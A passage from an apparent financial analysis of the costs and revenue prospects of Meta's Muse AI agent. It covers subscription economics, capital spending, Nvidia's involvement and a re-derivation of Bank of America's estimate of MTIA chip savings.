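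Subscriptions don't necessarily help Meta pay for Muse. 董 calculates that someone who used the whole allowance of the $20 plan would cost Meta about $488 a month for the model alone. People who subscribe because they have run out of free tokens are a particular problem. By the same estimate, they were already costing Meta about $97 a month before they subscribed. The best subscribers for Meta are people who want a particular feature, such as phone calls, and use little else.

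Meta seems to recognise the problem. According to 字母AI, the company said on 12 October that it would offer Muse Wonder's new abilities to subscribers first and later use it to develop specialised models for more people. This probably explains why reports of the British and EU launches still named Muse Spark. The better model may attract paying customers, but giving it to everyone would be expensive.

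#### The forecast of revenue per user

According to Bell, Zuckerberg forecast in October that Muse would eventually earn more per user than Meta's apps. That is a high target. He told investors that the apps bring in several hundred dollars a year from the average American user, then clarified that this average was for people who already use Muse. These early adopters may be unusually valuable to advertisers. Morgan Stanley puts Meta's worldwide average at only about $70.

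If "several hundred" means $300, a 1 percent fee would raise that much only if each user spent $30,000 a year through Muse. That is 150 purchases of $200, or about three a week. Meta would almost certainly need other income.

Nowak expects Meta to build something like its advertising auctions, in which companies bid for an agent's business. That could raise much more than a small flat fee. But Reece welcomed the fee because it avoided some of the bad incentives of advertising, and an auction could bring them back. An agent looking for a hotel might have a reason to prefer the one that paid Meta the most.

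### Meta's spending and cash

Muse is still cheap by Meta's standards. At Morgan Stanley's central estimate of cost, 2.73 million daily users would cost about $1.2 billion a year, which is less than two days of Meta's revenue at the third quarter's rate of $64.6 billion a quarter. But a billion daily users would cost $445 billion a year at the same rate per user, more than the $256 billion in revenue that the bank forecasts for Meta in 2026. If the cost per user fell tenfold, the bill would be $44.5 billion, which Meta could plausibly pay.

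Meta has to buy much of the hardware before any of this revenue arrives. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that capital spending was $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. The company expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in all of 2026. Its free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and equipment purchases, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion.

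A legal settlement of nearly $10 billion over young people's use of social media cut into profit that quarter, but it doesn't explain most of the fall in cash flow. 字母AI notes that Meta will pay it in instalments. Operations still brought in $32.8 billion, less than Meta spent on equipment and related leases.

In late October, Meta sought money from investors. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia’s new Vera Rubin chips are heading to Meta*, reported a fundraising target of $95 billion. TechSpot's *Meta gets $3 billion from Nvidia* reported that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of Meta's shares. All three sell chips to Meta or help design chips for it, so some of the money they invest may return to them as orders.

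Zuckerberg argued that besides running Muse, Meta could use the hardware to improve its advertising systems or sell access to its models. This makes it less risky to build ahead of demand, though if Muse grew quickly, it and those other uses would need the same chips.

### Nvidia's part in running Muse

Nvidia announced in October that it would work with Meta to improve training and inference for the Muse agent and its models. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Bets $3 Billion On Meta*, reported that the companies would optimise Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new hardware generation, for the Muse models. The $3 billion is what Nvidia planned to invest in Meta's shares, not the price of a chip order. At its third-quarter rate, Meta spends that much on equipment and buildings in about eight days.

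The announcement is the strongest public evidence about which chips will run Muse's models. The exact mix in use now is unconfirmed. Morgan Stanley assumed Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for its estimate, but Meta could also use AMD GPUs for some of the work.

Meta has not said publicly that its MTIA chips run any part of Muse. They might, since Iris, for one, can run generative models, but Meta would have good reason to publicise such a success. Six weeks after presenting Arke, it announced plans for making Muse cheaper with Nvidia.

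Meta's MTIA chips may help Muse indirectly, even if Muse never runs on them. If Meta moves more of its recommendation work to MTIA, it can use the freed GPUs for Muse. Having its own chips also gives Meta more bargaining power on prices with Nvidia and AMD. Susan Li has cited "supply chain leverage" as one benefit of the programme.

### The $8.5 billion estimate

Bank of America estimates that Meta could save about $8.5 billion in 2027 by using its own chips. *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027* (Duprey, 2026) lists the bank's assumptions. The bank expects Meta to deploy 5 to 6 gigawatts of its own capacity that year for about $200 billion. It assumes that chips make up 60 percent of the cost and that Meta's chips are about 40 percent cheaper than other companies'.

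Duprey writes that multiplying these figures gives the $8.5 billion, but 60 percent of $200 billion is $120 billion, and 40 percent of that is $48 billion. The bank must also have assumed that MTIA would replace only some of the chips Meta would otherwise buy. A share of about 18 percent produces the published figure. That is roughly one gigawatt out of five or six, which is close to the MTIA capacity Meta has committed to deploying by about September 2027, so the estimate is more reasonable than Duprey's explanation of it.

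The saving could still be much smaller. If Arke arrives late and Meta can deploy only half as many of its own chips in 2027, the saving falls to a little over $4 billion. A discount of 20 percent instead of 40 would have the same effect. The saving also depends on whether the bank means 40 percent less per chip or 40 percent less for the same amount of work. If it means per chip, and each chip does 30 percent less work than the GPU it replaces, Meta has to buy more of them and saves only about $3 billion.

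Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, has made the bolder claim that custom chips outperform GPUs at half the cost. But Broadcom makes money by helping to design custom chips, and Meta has yet to run Arke in large numbers.

Even $8.5 billion would be only about 4 percent of the $200 billion, and it covers all of Meta's AI work, not just Muse. If the bank's assumptions held for Muse and every request ran on MTIA, the cost of running the model would fall by about 24 percent, because chips are 60 percent of that cost and would be 40 percent cheaper. Morgan Stanley's central estimate would drop only from $37 a month to about $31, because MTIA would not make the virtual machines cheaper. To meet Zuckerberg's target of a tenfold reduction, it would have to fall below $4.
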